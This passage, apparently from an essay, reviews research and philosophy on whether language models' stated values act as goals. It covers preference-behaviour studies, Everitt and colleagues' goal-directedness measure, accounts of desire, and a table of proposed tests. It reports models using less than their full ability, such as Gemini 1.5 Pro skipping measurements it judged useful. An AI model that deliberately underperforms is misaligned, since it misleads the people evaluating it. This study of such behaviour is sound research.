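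Zhou and Ackerman report that a 2026 study by Slama and others found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. The preferences that models express in answers also imperfectly predict their choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used such answers to predict what models would do in the final round of each game, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

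Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found that the stated preferences of several Anthropic models correlated reliably with their behaviour overall, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. They asked the models what they would most like to talk about, then let them explore four virtual rooms. One room held letters on the model's favoured topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. The models moved between rooms by writing commands, which had consequences because they determined what the model would read next.

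The correlation may arise simply because a model tends to drift towards a topic. Such a model might name the topic when asked for a favourite and also open letters about it, without doing either in pursuit of a goal. Tagliabue and Dung also tried adding costs and rewards, which better tests how much a model will give up for a topic. They accept that their results aren't strong evidence of preferences on more demanding definitions of preference.

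Values can affect a model's actions when they are part of its instructions. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) describes agents that were prompted to hold a particular human value and then used websites. The prompt made actions that fit the value more likely, but some agents cited the value and then did something generic, such as clicking on discounts in the name of "universalism" (concern for all people and for nature). Mentioning a value just before acting is therefore weak evidence that the value led to the action.

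### Telling a lack of effort from a lack of ability

A model might also fail to bring about what it values because it isn't able to. Zhou and Ackerman dealt with this by comparing each model with itself. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure ability directly, and define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it has been given:

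goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the model measures well enough to reach 18. If it reaches 17, it has gained 2 of the 3 centimetres it could have added to the random average, so its score is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. A clumsier model that reaches 16, the most it can manage, scores 1 even though its tower is shorter. General measures of goal-directedness, such as MacDermott's, don't distinguish the two models in this way.

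Everitt and his co-authors find out what a model can do by testing each step of the task separately. In the tower task, the model can measure a block repeatedly, but each measurement is slightly wrong, so it needs several for a good estimate. The researchers first record the model's errors when its only task is to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate the tower it would build if it measured every block that carefully, and compare it with the tower the model actually builds.

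Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The length of the conversation doesn't explain most of this difference, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation.

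In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements. It added "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor tower. This is a small version of the unmoved caretaker case, because the model identified an easy step that would help and didn't take it.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do. The models also ranked in much the same order on different tasks, including one that tested whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests that a model's tendency to use its abilities is fairly stable.

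The method assumes that a model knows how to combine the steps, and the records of the runs mostly support this. It also can't show whether a model uses less than its full ability because something else outweighs the task. Companies may train models to keep answers short and finish quickly. If so, the model that skipped the extra measurements is more like the divided caretaker than the unmoved one. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals that came from the prompt, so a model could score 1 on the tower task even if none of the values it states influenced what it does.

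### Whether a language model can have desires

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein divide the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires into whether they have internal representations of the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They argue that language models have such representations, based partly on experiments with probes, but find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive.

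The main objection is that a model's dispositions may come from the prompt rather than the model. The same model can play a miser or a saint on request, and GPT-4.1's preference in partners changed with a first name. Goldstein and Levinstein could reply that people also behave differently at work and at home. That is fair, but people usually keep some aims in both places, and anyone who argues that language models have desires needs to find something similarly stable in them.

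A model can also represent information without being disposed to act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied a model that moved around a simple world described in text, where the researchers knew the best move at every point. The model's internal activity often reflected the information it needed more reliably than its moves did. Targeted edits to information that probes could easily read also had comparatively little effect on what the model did.

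Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make a stronger claim about language agents, which are programs built around a language model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the agents of Smallville, a simulated town. The program stores each agent's experiences as sentences in a "memory stream" and feeds the important ones to the language model, which writes a plan for the next day. It also periodically prompts the model to draw general conclusions about the agent's values and relationships. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that stored sentences like these can function as beliefs and desires do in people.

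If the caretaker were such an agent, "I value a clean river" would go into her memory, and the program could retrieve it the next morning when the model planned her day. This would give her stated value a way to affect her actions, which the unmoved caretaker seems to lack.

A critic can object that the agent is only following a script, since it would presumably plan just as readily for a dirty river if a programmer changed the sentence to "I value a dirty river". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that a desire is still a desire even if someone else put it there or could easily remove it. This seems right if the question is only whether the agent has a goal, because the agent is selecting actions to get a clean river while the sentence guides its plans. But the sentence may be in memory without guiding anything, as the agents that clicked on discounts show.

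David Chalmers proposes a less demanding concept, the quasi-desire. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the desire, whether or not it is conscious or really wants anything. Researchers can use the term to describe and predict what a model does without first settling what kind of mind it has, if any.

Quasi-desires may be too easy to have, since Dennett's lectern can be interpreted as wanting to stay put. Chalmers could limit them to interpretations that are useful for prediction, as Dennett does. But this still doesn't settle how to describe a system whose statements and work suggest different desires. Zhou and Ackerman's models are easy to interpret as preferring one outcome when they answer questions, and as indifferent when they write essays. Schwitzgebel would probably call this another in-between case.

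### What would show that a stated value is a goal

These philosophers disagree about what a desire is, but they could agree on experiments that show whether a stated value determines which actions a model takes. The table uses a model that says it values clean rivers. Before each test, researchers would have to check, as Everitt and his co-authors do, that the model can do what the test requires.

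| Test | If a clean river is a goal | If the statement is only a pattern of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Good work on an unrelated task will pay for cleaning a river | It works better than it does for an outcome it ranks low | Its work is no better |
| An action that used to clean the river now pollutes it | It stops taking the action | It carries on as before |
| While doing another job, it comes across a cheap way to prevent a spill, and nobody has mentioned its values | It takes the opportunity, or asks whether it may | It ignores it |
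| Its usual way of helping stops working | It looks for another way | It stops, or repeats the old action |
| The prompt uses different words or gives it a different name, but the effects are the same | It still acts for the river | Its choices change with the wording |
| Researchers alter the internal state that represents clean rivers as good | Its statements and its actions both change | Only its statements change |

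No single row is decisive. A model might ignore the spill because its makers trained it to stick to its assigned job, so it would also help to test it with explicit permission to act. A model might pass the first test because it takes the mention of a river as a hint about what the user wants, so some of the tests should not mention the value at all. Companies also train models both to express certain values and to behave in certain ways, so a match between what a model says and what it does in familiar situations could come from two separate habits. A match in situations unlike anything in the model's training would be much better evidence.

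The tests would also miss some values that guide a model's actions. Many values that models state, such as honesty, are ones that a person would usually honour rather than promote. Like Clara with her friend's secret, a model could refuse to lie without doing anything to make other people lie less. A better test of honesty would give the model a task that it can complete only by lying. If it gives up the task in many settings, including ones where nobody has mentioned honesty or seems likely to check, then its stated value is affecting its actions, even though a more honest world is not its goal.
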